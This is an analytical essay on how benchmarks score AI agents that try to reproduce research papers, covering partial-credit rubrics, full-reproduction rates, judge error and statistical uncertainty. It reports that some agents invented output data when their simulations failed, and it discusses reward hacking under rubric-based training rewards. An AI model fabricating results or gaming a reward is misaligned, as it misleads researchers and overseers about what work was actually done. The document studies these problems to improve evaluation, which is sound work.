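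That average was 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1 on the same papers. The experts did far better on code than on execution or results. Their 8.9% on result leaves is the better measure of how many of the papers' findings they reproduced.

None of the three attempts was a full reproduction. Their execution scores averaged 20.4%, for a total of 61.2%, so no single attempt could have scored higher than that. Each must therefore have failed some execution leaves.

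These figures come from the best of three attempts, so they are higher than a typical expert's would be. But Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert needs at least several days to replicate one of these papers, and the 48 hours included time when experiments ran unattended. People usually write code before they run it and compare results last, so the low result score may partly reflect unfinished work.

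### The 2025 agents

The same split looks worse for the agents OpenAI tested. The agents' figures are averages over all 20 papers, and the human figures over three.

| Attempt | Total | Code | Execution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, main experiment | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main experiment | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, kept working for 12 hours | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
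| o1, kept working for 36 hours | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best human attempts, 48 hours | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The agents earned almost all of their points from code, which carries about half of the weight. In the main experiment, Claude beat o1 by nearly 8 points because it wrote more acceptable code, even though o1 scored three times as high on execution.

The totals also make the agents look closer to the human experts than they were. The human total is 1.6 times o1's 36-hour total, but the human result score is more than six times o1's. Some of that difference may come from the choice of papers.

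Running time is another check, and it doesn't depend on a judge. The agents' reproduction scripts ran for five and a half minutes on average. They may have finished quickly because they crashed, the agents cut the experiments down, or the experiments were small to begin with. But if a paper's main result took days of training, a five-minute script almost certainly didn't reproduce it, whatever the code looks like.

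This check works better if the scorer estimates in advance how much computing time each result needs. Salunkhe and colleagues did this for RECLAIM and gave each agent a matching allowance of time on H100 GPUs. Across 400 attempts, the agents used 1,888 of the 10,208 hours available. The allowance was 96 hours for each of the 12 most demanding papers. The 48 attempts at those papers used 6.2% of the time available for them and reproduced one result.

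### Benchmarks that publish both numbers

PaperBench's full-reproduction rate was zero for every agent in 2025. Several other benchmarks publish a partial score and a full-reproduction rate side by side.

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 461 tasks built from 51 machine-learning papers. The agent gets a research question, an outline of the method, and the authors' code without the scripts that would answer the question. It doesn't see the paper. It has up to 40 minutes to design an experiment, complete the code, run it and draw a conclusion. A language model grades the design, the implementation and the conclusion, and a separate program checks whether the code runs on a clean machine.

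The best configuration was o3-mini working through OpenHands, a framework for coding agents. It scored 18.4% on design, 20.3% on implementation and 21.0% on conclusions, and 15.0% of its tested code ran. Only 0.5% of its attempts got everything right and had working code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better on implementation (35.0%) and execution (33.2%), but only 0.4% of its attempts were complete in this sense. The 0.5% and 0.4% rates correspond to one or two tasks each, so the difference between them isn't meaningful.

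Kon and colleagues also applied their criteria cumulatively to the attempts whose code they had run. With only a check for cheating, the average score was 20.6%. Requiring a correct design and conclusion lowered it to 3.7%, adding a correct implementation lowered it to 0.4%, and adding code that runs lowered it to 0.2%. Scoring each criterion separately gives credit for successes that have little to do with one another. An agent can write a plausible conclusion without running an experiment to support it, and code can run with a dummy in place of the real method.

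In physics, PRBench gives much more weight to results. Qiu and colleagues assign 60% of the score to the accuracy of the output data, 30% to the code, and 5% each to understanding the method and to submitting all required files. They count an attempt as a full success only if it scores above 90% on all four. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall, and no agent fully succeeded on any of the 30 tasks.

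Even with these weights, easy credit makes up a large part of the totals. The best agent scored 78% on understanding the method and 92% on completeness. Together, these two dimensions have a tenth of the weight but supplied 8.5 of its 34 points, a quarter of the total. For DeepSeek V3.2, they supplied 7.4 of 18.5 points, or 40%. Some agents also invented output data when their simulations failed, and the resulting files can earn credit for looking complete.

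The newest of these benchmarks, *PAPERBENCHX*, divides its 3,168 criteria into modelling (setting up the right scientific model), execution, and validation (checking whether the output supports the paper's claim). GPT-6 Astra had the best partial score, 59.08%, and the best full-reproduction rate, 13.98%. It scored 72.7% on modelling, 69.4% on execution and 52.8% on validation.

Of the 930 attempts by all ten configurations, 304 scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution. Those 304 averaged 58% on validation, and only 53 of them (17%) passed the benchmark's 90% threshold for a full reproduction, so high scores on modelling and execution did not mean that an attempt was nearly finished.

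An attempt can earn a respectable score without reproducing a paper's main finding. In one task, about a smartphone design with eight antennas, Claude Opus 5 ran detailed simulations that converged properly and got several secondary quantities right. But the simulated antennas missed the paper's central targets for impedance matching and efficiency. The attempt still scored 41.3%, almost the same as the human average on PaperBench.

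| Benchmark | Best agent's partial score | What counts as full success | Full success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-Bench | 15% to 21% on each aspect | Every aspect correct, and the code runs | 0.5% |
| PRBench | 34% | Above 90% on all four dimensions | 0% |
| PAPERBENCHX | 59.1% | Weighted total above 90% | 14.0% |
| RECLAIM | 5.1 out of 10 | One chosen result reproduced within a tolerance | 27% |

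The rows aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks tested different agents and the EXP-Bench models are much older than those in PAPERBENCHX. But how strict each definition is probably explains part of the pattern. RECLAIM requires a single number from each paper and often supplies the authors' code, so an attempt has fewer ways to fail.

### Completing many steps

Some gap between the average partial-credit score and the rate of full reproduction is unavoidable, because a full reproduction requires every step to succeed in the same attempt. Suppose a replication has twenty steps, and an agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right. On average it will complete 90% of the steps, but it will complete all twenty in only about 12% of attempts (0.9^20).

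| Chance of passing each step | Average score | Passes all 20 | Passes at least 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 12% | 39% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% | 98% |

The last column shows the effect of a threshold like the one in PAPERBENCHX. With twenty equally weighted steps, a score above 90% requires at least 19 passes. Allowing one failure more than triples the success rate of an agent that passes 90% of steps.

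Longer rubrics are much harder to pass in full. To have a 50% chance of passing all 192 leaves of the median PaperBench rubric, an agent would need to pass each leaf 99.6% of the time.

This formula can't convert an average into a full-reproduction rate, because real steps aren't independent. An average of 90% is compatible with any full-reproduction rate from zero to 90%. The rate is 90% if an agent completes every step on nine papers and none on the tenth, and zero if it completes the same eighteen steps on every paper and fails the last two.

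Differences in difficulty between papers raise the share of papers that an agent completes in full. Suppose each paper has twenty steps, and an agent passes 99% of steps on the easier half of the papers and 81% on the harder half. Its average is still 90%, but it completes all twenty steps on 42% of papers, instead of the 12% it would complete if all the papers were equally difficult.

The PAPERBENCHX results show this kind of clustering. The 80 full reproductions came from only 22 of the 93 tasks, whereas about 55 tasks would have had at least one if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed. EXP-Bench weakly suggests that success at design, implementation and conclusion is also correlated. On that benchmark, o3-mini got all three fully right on 1.4% of tasks, compared with at most 0.8% expected if they were independent (18.4% × 20.3% × 21.0%), but 1.4% is only about six tasks.

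Suppose instead that each of the twenty steps requires the one before it, and the agent has a 90% chance of passing each step it reaches. The chance of finishing is still 12%, but the average score falls to 40%, because an agent that fails one step also misses every later one. An average score of 40% would then indicate a much better chance of finishing than the same average from twenty independent steps, where finishing would be practically impossible.

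Other kinds of dependence lower the full-reproduction rate. An agent with limited time may neglect one experiment to finish another, so success on one makes failure on the other more likely. The last steps may also be much harder than the rest. The 304 attempts that did well on modelling and execution were weakest on validation.

Matching a result is also unusually sensitive to small mistakes. Qiu and colleagues describe a physics program that had the right overall structure but lacked a single factor of *i*, the square root of −1, which made the whole array of results invalid. In another task, a program left out a routine for reordering data, and this moved a light pulse out of the time window the agent was supposed to study. Such errors often don't cause a crash, so the agent gets no warning that its work isn't finished.

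### The case for the percentage

PaperBench gives partial credit because a score that overstates how close agents are to a full reproduction can still be the best measure of their improvement. Kon and colleagues defend their own partial scores similarly.

Partial scores remain useful even after some attempts succeed. In PAPERBENCHX, four configurations each fully reproduced seven tasks, but their partial scores ranged from 40.8% for GLM-5.3 to 52.5% for Claude Opus 5. An agent that moved from the bottom of that range to the top would have made real progress on many tasks without fully reproducing any more of them.

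The partial score also ranks the ten configurations in nearly the same order as the full-reproduction rate, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the benchmark calculates both figures from the same rubric scores.

A run with a high rubric score can still fail a separate check of the outcome. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compares rubric scores with a strict test of the final answer in tasks about how molecules are arranged in tissue. The rubric gave some credit to 94% of the 770 runs, so it provided far more information than the strict test. But the correlation between average rubric scores and pass rates was only 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). Only 34% of runs in the top tenth of rubric scores passed, and in the middle of the range a higher score didn't reliably mean a higher pass rate.

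Averages over many tasks are better evidence than single scores. An agent that averages 59% across 93 tasks is very likely better than one that averages 28%. We can be much less sure that a single attempt scoring 55% is closer to reproducing its paper than another scoring 45%, especially if the first earned its extra points on code.

Falck, Sabri and colleagues, whose work on training is discussed below, plot the share of tasks on which each agent scores above a given threshold, for every possible threshold. Readers can find the full-reproduction rate at whatever cut-off they prefer and see whether an agent improved by finishing more tasks or by failing less badly.

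### Using the score as a training reward

Benchmarks use rubric scores to measure what an agent has done, but developers can also use them as rewards in training, as Lv and colleagues did. The agent can then learn to collect any credit that is easier to earn than the progress it represents.

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used rubric scores in this way in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. In each of their 310 tasks, an agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has to recreate the figure from a new experiment, in one hour and with a seventh of a GPU. The agent may run a smaller version of the experiment if it stays faithful to the paper's claim. They trained Faraday, a fairly small model that directs a larger coding agent, on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers, and kept 68 tasks from other sciences for testing.

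The judge, itself a coding agent, scores an attempt from 0 to 1 on five dimensions:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent acted honestly and followed its instructions

The reward is the plain average of the five scores, so high scores on some can offset a low score on another. An attempt with zero for honesty and full marks on the other four would still get 0.8. In practice, a made-up figure should also lose marks for the experiment, but the formula doesn't force the total to zero.

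Training gives developers a stronger reason to use partial credit than benchmarking does. Faraday's training method has the model attempt the same task eight times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If only full reproductions earned a reward, and 2% of attempts achieved one, all eight attempts would fail 85% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

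But the differences within the group also determine what the model learns. If the 2025 agents had been trained with PaperBench scores as the reward, training would have favoured whichever attempt contained the largest amount of acceptable code, and might have led to better code without any more results.

Falck and colleagues hid the rubrics from the agent. They also hid the original figure from the model that wrote the rubrics, so that the criteria would focus on the claim instead of details such as the range of an axis. The judge could inspect and rerun the agent's code, and they averaged three of its assessments to reduce noise. Hiding the rubric gives less protection in training than in a single test, because after thousands of scored attempts a model can learn what earns credit without reading the criteria.

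Faraday, the trained model, scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the test tasks. It did better than either on resemblance, support for the claim and depth of experiment, and about as well as Claude on honesty and faithful implementation. The gains therefore weren't limited to code that looks right. In one attempt, Faraday stopped its coding agent from setting a network's values by hand and had it train the network instead.

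The evidence from human graders is less conclusive. Falck and colleagues had experts rank attempts on the tasks where their judge disagreed most with a simpler one. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.19, compared with 0.30 between two experts. Choosing disputed tasks probably lowered both figures. In another test, experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but the judge had already given Faraday a large lead in all 41. Neither test shows how much of the average gain an independent expert would confirm.

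Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole attempt afterwards may leave less room for **reward hacking**, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. They don't yet know whether this holds at larger scale. Research on other rubric rewards, mostly for written answers, gives reasons for caution. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a model can learn to exploit a weighted sum, in which high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others. It also describes an alternative, which is to group criteria and give credit only if the whole group passes. For a replication, a group could be the code, the run and the result for one experiment.

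A better judge solves only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose rubric score rose with training, even under strong judges. When similar judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers became wordier, less relevant and less accurate, and the rubric's criteria didn't penalize these faults enough. A replication rubric that rewards every component of a method but never checks that the components work together could have the same effect.

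Developers can look for such problems during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests the model every 20 training steps on tasks unlike those used in training. The judge that supplies the reward grades each answer, as does a stronger judge from a different model family. A growing gap between their scores is a sign that the model is learning to exploit the first judge. The method also tracks the share of criteria that the first judge passes and the second rejects.

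Developers could also count how many papers the agent fully reproduces from a set kept out of training, using a check on the results that isn't part of the reward. If the rubric score keeps rising while this count stays flat, the agent is probably gaining points without getting closer to reproducing papers. Training may change the relationship between the score and the count, so developers would need to repeat the count for each new version of the model.

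## Checking whether the score understates progress

A percentage can also make an attempt look further from success than it is. Suppose a submission to the toy rubric is complete and correct, except that the first line of its reproduction script points to a folder that exists only on the agent's machine. Like the missing package described earlier, the wrong path makes the submission fail every execution and result leaf, so it scores 43.75%. Correcting the path would raise the score to 100%.

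### One fault, many failed leaves

A submission whose code looks right but would never produce the paper's results also scores 43.75%. Both submissions have the same marks on all six leaves, so they would get the same score under any weights or combining rule. To tell them apart, someone has to fix the path and run the script again.

In PaperBench, a replicator who leaves out the script altogether can likewise lose nearly half of the marks, even if every program works.

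To check whether a score understates progress, a repairer fixes the fault in the script and reruns it, and a grader scores the new output. The report should give both scores, such as "43.75% as submitted, 100% after a one-line repair". The submitted score should remain the main result, because testing the script is part of the task. The repairer should not see the rubric and should change only things such as paths, package versions and missing commands, leaving the method, data and settings alone. Every submission should get the same time limit for repairs.

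Repairing a script is useful even if the score doesn't rise. A crash on the first line hides every later fault, and after the repair the script may stop at line 40 because the training code is wrong. In that case, the first failure made little difference to the score.

*Paper2Code* (2025), which presents the PaperCoder system, includes a similar procedure. PaperCoder writes only source code, so the researchers had a coding agent add the reproduction script that Code-Dev requires. In separate tests of whether the code ran, they used one language model to debug it, switched to a second if the same error persisted, and counted the modified lines. The line count is only a rough guide to the size of a repair, because changing one learning rate alters the experiment while correcting twenty file paths does not. It is better to publish the changes themselves.

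A benchmark can also limit how far a fault spreads. In *PAPERBENCHX*, a submission with a missing file loses credit only on the leaves that depend on that file. Its developers test this by corrupting one input, metric or figure panel in a submission and checking that no unrelated leaf loses credit. If the grading software fails to read a file, they withhold the mark until they fix the software. But only output from the clean run counts as evidence, so a submission whose script fails at its first line can still lose almost all its credit.

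The marks also don't show how serious a fault is. In a PAPERBENCHX task about coupling light into a chip, Kimi K3 had the highest modelling score, 83.6%, but one of its simulations returned "not a number" instead of results. Either a small slip in the input or a badly wrong model can cause that.

### How high can a score go?

A score of 60% shows more progress if the highest achievable score is 70% than if it is 100%. Even the original authors' code would probably score below 100% on PaperBench, because of the gaps and bugs mentioned earlier. Starace and colleagues point out that it also lacks the reproduction script, so an unmodified repository could get only a little over half of the marks.

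Nobody seems to have published a score for the authors' own code on PaperBench or Code-Dev. To test their judge, Starace and colleagues graded some submissions adapted from authors' code, but these were partial replications, so they don't show how high a complete one would score. In *Paper2Code*, a language model gave the authors' own repositories average ratings of 4.80 to 4.84 out of 5. It made these ratings without a reference to compare each repository with, and they are weak evidence of how many PaperBench leaves the code would pass.

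Missing information in the papers could also lower the highest score a replication can reach. In their study of research packages for AI agents, Liu and colleagues checked 8,921 PaperBench requirements from 23 papers, including some outside the benchmark's 20. The papers' PDFs fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements overall and 37.3% of the code requirements. Missing settings such as learning rates made up 26.2% of the gaps.

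The ceiling is higher than 45.4%, though, because PaperBench's addendum fills some of the gaps, and a replicator can guess a standard setting or find it in an earlier paper. Qwen's reported 93.0 on Code-Dev suggests that agents can satisfy nearly all the code leaves, if the judge graded them correctly. The ceiling is at least as high as any correctly graded score.

Agents that had both the paper and the authors' code scored 57.4% in Liu and colleagues' study, but that isn't an upper limit either, because the score partly reflects what the agents could finish within their budgets. On the FRE paper, the agent with the authors' code struggled with the software it needed and completed only three training attempts. The agent with the research package rewrote the code for a different software library and trained 17 models.

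If someone did measure a good reference solution, the simplest correction would be:

rescaled score = submission's score ÷ reference solution's score

In TwinLab-Bench, experts' solutions averaged 97.8 out of 100, so dividing by that average would raise the best model's score from 45.0 to 46.0. The correction could be much larger for PaperBench. If reference solutions averaged 70% on the three papers that the human experts attempted, the experts' 41.4% would become 59%.

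This formula can overstate a submission's score when the submission passes leaves that the reference solution failed. Suppose the reference scores 80% and a submission scores 40%, including 10 percentage points from leaves that the reference failed. Dividing 40 by 80 gives 50%. But those 10 points were attainable, so the ceiling is at least 90% and the rescaled score is at most 44%. Because later submissions can raise the estimated ceiling, the original percentage should always appear beside the rescaled one.

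Correcting for the ceiling doesn't guarantee a flattering result, as a study of software shows. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI. It then compared their decisions with the results of a benchmark's automatic tests. Maintainers can reject good work too, so METR used their decisions on human-written changes as a baseline, according to daily.dev's summary. Even after this correction, the AI's success rate was only about half the benchmark's figure.

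For replication, the reference should be a working solution with the script and any missing experiments added. PAPERBENCHX's experts wrote one for every task and reran it on a clean machine, which showed that each experiment can finish within the limits. The 71 tasks that no agent fully reproduced were therefore feasible, though hard for the agents. Building and checking each task took about ten hours of expert work.

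### Near misses and valid alternatives

A result leaf with a 5% tolerance scores a number that is 6% off as zero, the same as one that is ten times too large. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, measured how far off the numbers were when an agent, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to reproduce 111 physics papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for calculating the properties of materials. Of 571 numerical claims, 75.8% came within 5% of the published value and 83.2% within 10%. Nearly a third of the claims that missed the 5% limit were therefore within 10%.

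In the cancer-registry study described earlier, only about 15% of the failed claims were that close. The share of near misses depends on the field and the kind of claim, so a scorer has to measure it. The scorer can do this by recording the deviation for each failed numerical leaf, which adds very little work. Graded leaves would give some of these near misses partial credit.

Some large deviations from a paper's published results are only differences in units. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software on 48 economics and political science papers that people had already verified as reproducible. The agents received the data and a description of the methods, but neither the original code nor the results. A program compared their tables with the published ones, number by number. The researchers looked informally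 at the largest deviations, and most seemed to come from units, such as a paper that reported dollars when the dataset was in cents.

Suppose a paper reports an effect of 1.25 dollars with a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.50, and the agent reports 125 cents with a standard error of 50. If the units are ignored, the agent's effect is off by 9,900%, but both effects are 2.5 standard errors from zero. A scorer can check for a mismatch in units by dividing each of the agent's numbers by the published one. If the ratio is 100 for every amount of money in a table, the cause is almost certainly the units.

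**Valid alternatives** are harder to detect because the submission does differ from the original. One of the 48 papers reported an F-statistic without specifying which version. Claude Code used the version from its statistics library, and its table got a D. GPT-5.4, running in the OpenCode agent software, calculated the version used in the original code, and its table got a B. The description allowed either choice, so the difference in grades partly reflects a lucky guess.

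The language model that traced the differences between the agents' code and the originals attributed the largest share to gaps or errors in the papers' descriptions. People confirmed only 33 of the 49 causes they checked, so this ranking is uncertain.

When PAPERBENCHX's experts build each task, they decide which alternative methods are acceptable. The benchmark also accepts documented unit conversions, but it doesn't infer missing units. For a rubric already in use, someone who knows the field could read the failed leaves with the largest effective weights and check whether the submission met each requirement's purpose in another way. If it did, the scorer should reword the leaf and regrade every submission, so that no agent gets an exception.

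This kind of review can change a score substantially. In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce a paper's results by running its released code. The benchmark's developers reported on *CORE-Bench Hard* that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with different agent software, especially after they fixed a few grading errors by hand, and they declared the benchmark solved. AIGazine's *Anthropic's Opus 4.5 hits 95% on tough AI research benchmark* gives the score as 78% before the manual review and 95% after it. Reviewing only failed items can only raise a score, so the review should also include some items that passed.

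Sometimes a correct replication fails because the paper is wrong. Huang describes a paper that reported a gap of 571 units between two electron energies in thin layers of tungsten disulfide. The agent got 429, a quarter lower, which would fail any reasonable tolerance. But with the same procedure, the agent came within 2% of the paper's value for a related material, molybdenum disulfide, and experiments have measured the gap in tungsten disulfide at 400 to 410, so the agent was probably right. Without the second material as a control, a scorer could easily have blamed the agent's code.

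### Counting claims or counting papers

Huang's numbers look very different when the unit is a whole paper. A paper counted as exact only if every claim the agent attempted fell within a tolerance the agent had set itself, and only 6 of the 111 papers met that standard. A paper counted as qualitatively correct if the numbers were slightly off but the physical explanation still held. Of the 110 papers that could be scored, 90.9% were either exact or qualitatively correct.

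Requiring every claim to succeed explains part of the drop from 75.8% of claims to 5% of papers. Each paper had about five numerical claims. If each claim had an independent 75.8% chance of coming within 5%, all five would come within 5% in about a quarter of papers. The rest of the drop probably comes from tolerances tighter than 5%.

The count of exact papers understates progress because one small offset has the same effect as a complete failure. The count of claims is too generous because the agent decided which claims were in scope, and the others didn't count. If the agent attempts five of a paper's ten claims and matches four, it has matched 80% of the claims in scope but only 40% of the paper's claims. Easy claims also count as much as central ones. The agent came within 5% on 62 of 63 claims about lattice constants, which describe the spacing of atoms in a crystal.

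The social-science study has a similar spread. Kohler and colleagues graded each number from A (within 2% of the original) to F (missing), then averaged the grades by table and by paper. A regression coefficient estimates how strongly one thing is associated with another, and its sign shows the direction of the association.

| What counts as success | Highest share for any agent |
|---|---|
| A coefficient has the right sign | 91% |
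| A coefficient is within 1.96 standard errors of the original | Over 80% |
| A coefficient matches exactly after rounding | Over 40% |
| A table averages an A | About 25% |
| A paper averages an A | About 20% |
| A paper averages an A or B | 63% |

The lowest share of coefficients with the right sign was 75%, only 7 percentage points higher than if the agent had guessed that every coefficient was positive. The shares for coefficients also leave out any that the agent didn't produce. The agent with 91% produced 86% of the coefficients it was assessed on, so it got the right sign on about 78% of the full set.

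A coefficient can pass the first two tests in the table even though the finding has disappeared. Suppose the original effect is 1.25 dollars with a standard error of 0.50, and the agent gets 0.30 with the same standard error. The sign is right, and the difference is 1.9 standard errors, just inside the limit. But the new effect is only 0.6 standard errors from zero, too small to distinguish from no effect.

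The grade for a whole paper can also understate how close a replication came. If every number in a replication were 5% too high, each would get a B, and the paper couldn't average an A. But an effect of $1.31 instead of $1.25 would almost never change a paper's conclusion.

Pooling coefficients from many papers also gives long papers too much influence. PaperBench avoids this by averaging within each paper first. The longest paper in this set had 384 coefficients and the shortest had 8, so the longest counts 48 times as much in a pooled percentage.

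Many of these problems would be avoided if the scorer reported how many of a paper's main findings the submission reproduced, using a list the rubric's writer had made in advance. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to 39 social-science studies that people had repeated with new data. The agent has to reach a verdict on one central claim per study, and it can also earn partial credit on 3,128 smaller checkpoints across the benchmark.

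Even scoring an agent on its verdict about a whole study can give it too much credit. In ReplicatorBench, 20 of the claims met the criteria for a successful replication and 19 didn't, so an agent that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time. The checkpoints help show whether an agent had a good reason for its answer.

### How much work is left

Neither these counts nor a score weighted by importance measures the time needed to finish a replication. The toy submission with the wrong path scores 43.75% and needs a minute's work, while the one that ran both experiments without matching either result scores 68.75%, and finding out why the results differ could take weeks.

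Reviewers can estimate the remaining work directly. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers reviewed 15 code changes written by AI agents and estimated how long a person would need to make each one usable. None was ready as it stood, and the average estimate was 42 minutes. The changes that had passed the human-written tests averaged 26 minutes, and each needed at least 15.

A replication scorer could ask an expert to estimate how long a submission would take to finish, listing working time and computing time separately. Rerunning a week of training may take ten minutes of a person's attention, but it still delays the result by a week. These estimates will probably be rough, so it would help to have people finish a few submissions and compare the actual times with the predictions.

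Some failed leaves can never be completed. Kohler and colleagues traced a substantial share of the differences between their agents' results and the original papers to data missing from the authors' files. If those data are private or lost, more work on the code won't recover the results. The expert should list these leaves separately, because counting them as unfinished work would understate how much of the achievable work is done.

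## Estimating the error in a score and reporting it

PaperBench reports an average score of 24.4% ± 0.7 for o1 in the set-up that kept it working for 12 hours. The 0.7 reflects only how much o1's results varied across repeated attempts at the same papers. Different papers or a different judge would also have given a different average. These three sources of error need separate estimates, because reducing one does little to reduce the others.

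### Variation between runs

In the same set-up, o3-mini attempted *Sequential Neural Score Estimation*, a paper on statistical inference, three times and scored 68%, 54% and 14%. The average is 45.5%. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs, which is 27.8 ÷ √3, or 16.1 points. With only three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side of the average, so it covers the whole scale from 0 to 100%.

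The published error for this paper is 13.1 points. It is lower because Starace and colleagues divided the sum of the squared deviations by 3, the number of runs, instead of by 2, the usual small-sample correction. This makes their per-paper errors for three runs about 18% too small.

Most papers varied less than this. For o1, the typical standard deviation between runs on the same paper was 7.3 points. With three runs on each of 20 papers, the standard error of the overall average is 7.3 ÷ √60, or 0.9 points. The published errors for this set-up are 0.7 for o1 and 0.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude's runs varied about as much as o1's. Those figures seem to come from only three overall averages, one per run, which can be close together by chance.

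### Variation between papers

o1's average scores on the 20 papers have a standard deviation of 10.9 points. If the papers are a sample from a larger group, the standard error is 10.9 ÷ √20, or 2.4 points, which is more than three times the published figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 30%.

The run error is enough to judge whether o1 would score about the same on these 20 papers next month. Judging how well o1 replicates machine-learning papers in general requires the larger error, 2.4 points. Even that may be too small, because PaperBench's selection rules excluded whole classes of papers.

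Extra runs barely reduce this error. The spread of o1's paper averages comes mostly from real differences between papers, and only about 15% of its variance comes from luck in the runs. Separating the two makes it possible to estimate the standard error for other designs:

| Design | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 papers, one run each | 20 | 2.8 points |
| 20 papers, three runs each | 60 | 2.4 points |
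| 20 papers, unlimited runs | no limit | 2.2 points |
| 40 papers, one run each | 40 | 2.0 points |

Running 40 papers once each would give a more precise average than running 20 papers three times each, and would take 40 attempts instead of 60. But each new paper needs its own rubric, while another attempt by o1 costs only about $470 in model fees, including grading. Several runs are also the only way to learn anything reliable about a single paper.

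When two agents attempt the same papers, the comparison between them is more precise than their separate errors imply. A hard paper lowers both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the variation between papers. In the 12-hour set-up, o1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 8.3 points and scored higher on 16 of the 20 papers. The standard error of that lead is 2.0 points when calculated from the 20 differences, but would be 3.0 if the two averages were treated as unrelated. The lead is more than four standard errors from zero, even though the agents' separate 95% intervals overlap slightly.

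### Why thousands of leaves don't make a large sample

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that 20 papers is a small number, but argue that focusing on it can be misleading because the benchmark tests agents on thousands of requirements. Those requirements give a detailed picture of how an agent did on each paper, but they add much less information about how it would do on other papers.

If the 8,316 leaves were independent and counted equally, an average score of 24.4% would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. The standard error calculated from the actual spread between the 20 papers is 2.4 points, roughly what 310 independent leaves would give. It is larger because leaves from the same paper share a method, a dataset and a reproduction script, so they tend to pass or fail together.

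This is also a reason to weight papers equally, so that *Challenges in Training PINNs*, which has 24% of all the leaves, counts for only 5% of the final score. Weighting papers by their number of leaves would have given o1 nearly the same average, 24.1%, but a much less stable one. A few long rubrics would have dominated it, and the 20 papers would have provided about as much information as nine equally weighted ones. Replacing o1's worst attempt at the PINN paper (0%) with its best (29%) would have moved the overall average by 6.8 points, compared with 1.4 under equal weighting.

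### Errors by the judge

PaperBench's standard judge, o3-mini, agreed with human graders with an F1 of 0.83 overall and 0.72 on code leaves. F1 combines two kinds of mistake, and their effects on a score are opposite. Let *a* be the false-pass rate, the share of truly failed leaves that the judge passes, and *b* the false-fail rate, the share of truly passed leaves that it fails. If *t* is the true score, the judge correctly passes (1 − *b*) of that share and wrongly passes *a* of the rest:

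observed score = (1 − b) × t + a × (1 − t) = a + (1 − a − b) × t

With a false-pass rate of 10% and a false-fail rate of 15%, this becomes 0.10 + 0.75*t*:

| True score | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 17.5% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 100% | 85% |

Such a judge scores poor submissions too high and good ones too low. It also shrinks every difference between scores by a quarter, so two agents that are truly 20 points apart appear 15 points apart. The mistakes cancel out only at a true score of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), which is 40% here.

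Grading more leaves doesn't remove this bias. If the judge's mistakes are independent, chance shifts the score of a submission with 192 equally weighted leaves by about 2.3 points, and the average of 60 such submissions by only 0.3. But the shift from 80% to 70% stays the same however many submissions the judge grades. Having the same judge grade everything three times doesn't remove it either.

**Reversing the formula** gives the simplest correction:

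estimated true score = (observed score − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. An observed score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.10) ÷ 0.75, or 80%. This works only if the scorer knows both rates for the submissions being scored, and if leaves with large weights have the same rates as the others. Measuring the rates and correcting the score separately for each leaf type would be better, since the judge is less reliable on code than on results.

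The judge's error rates also depend on who wrote the submission. In the main experiment, o3-mini averaged 2.6% as an agent. With a false-pass rate of 10%, the formula would give a true score of −9.9%, which is impossible. The judge's false-pass rate on those weak submissions can't have been much above 2.6%, probably because missing code is easy to spot. It could be much higher for an agent that writes polished but wrong code. Suppose two agents both have an observed score of 40% and the judge's false-fail rate is 15% for both, but its false-pass rate is 5% for one and 20% for the other. Their true scores are 44% and 31%.

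Correcting a score also magnifies its other errors. Dividing by 0.75 turns a standard error of 2.4 points into one of 3.2 points. The two rates are estimates too. If they came from 200 truly failed leaves and 100 truly passed ones, they would add about 2.5 points of uncertainty to an observed score of 40%. The combined standard error would be about 4.1 points, or more if mistakes cluster within submissions. PaperBench's test of its judge covered only five submissions, so it is weak evidence about the judge's mistakes on a current agent's work.

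**Auditing the submissions themselves** avoids assuming that the rates carry over from one set of submissions to another. People regrade a random sample of leaves, chosen with probability proportional to their effective weights. The scorer then adds the average difference (human mark minus judge's mark) to the judge's score. Suppose the judge gives an agent 40%, and people regrade 300 leaves, overturning 36 passes and 18 fails. The correction is (18 − 36) ÷ 300, or −6 points, so the estimate is 34%, with a standard error from the audit of about 2.4 points.

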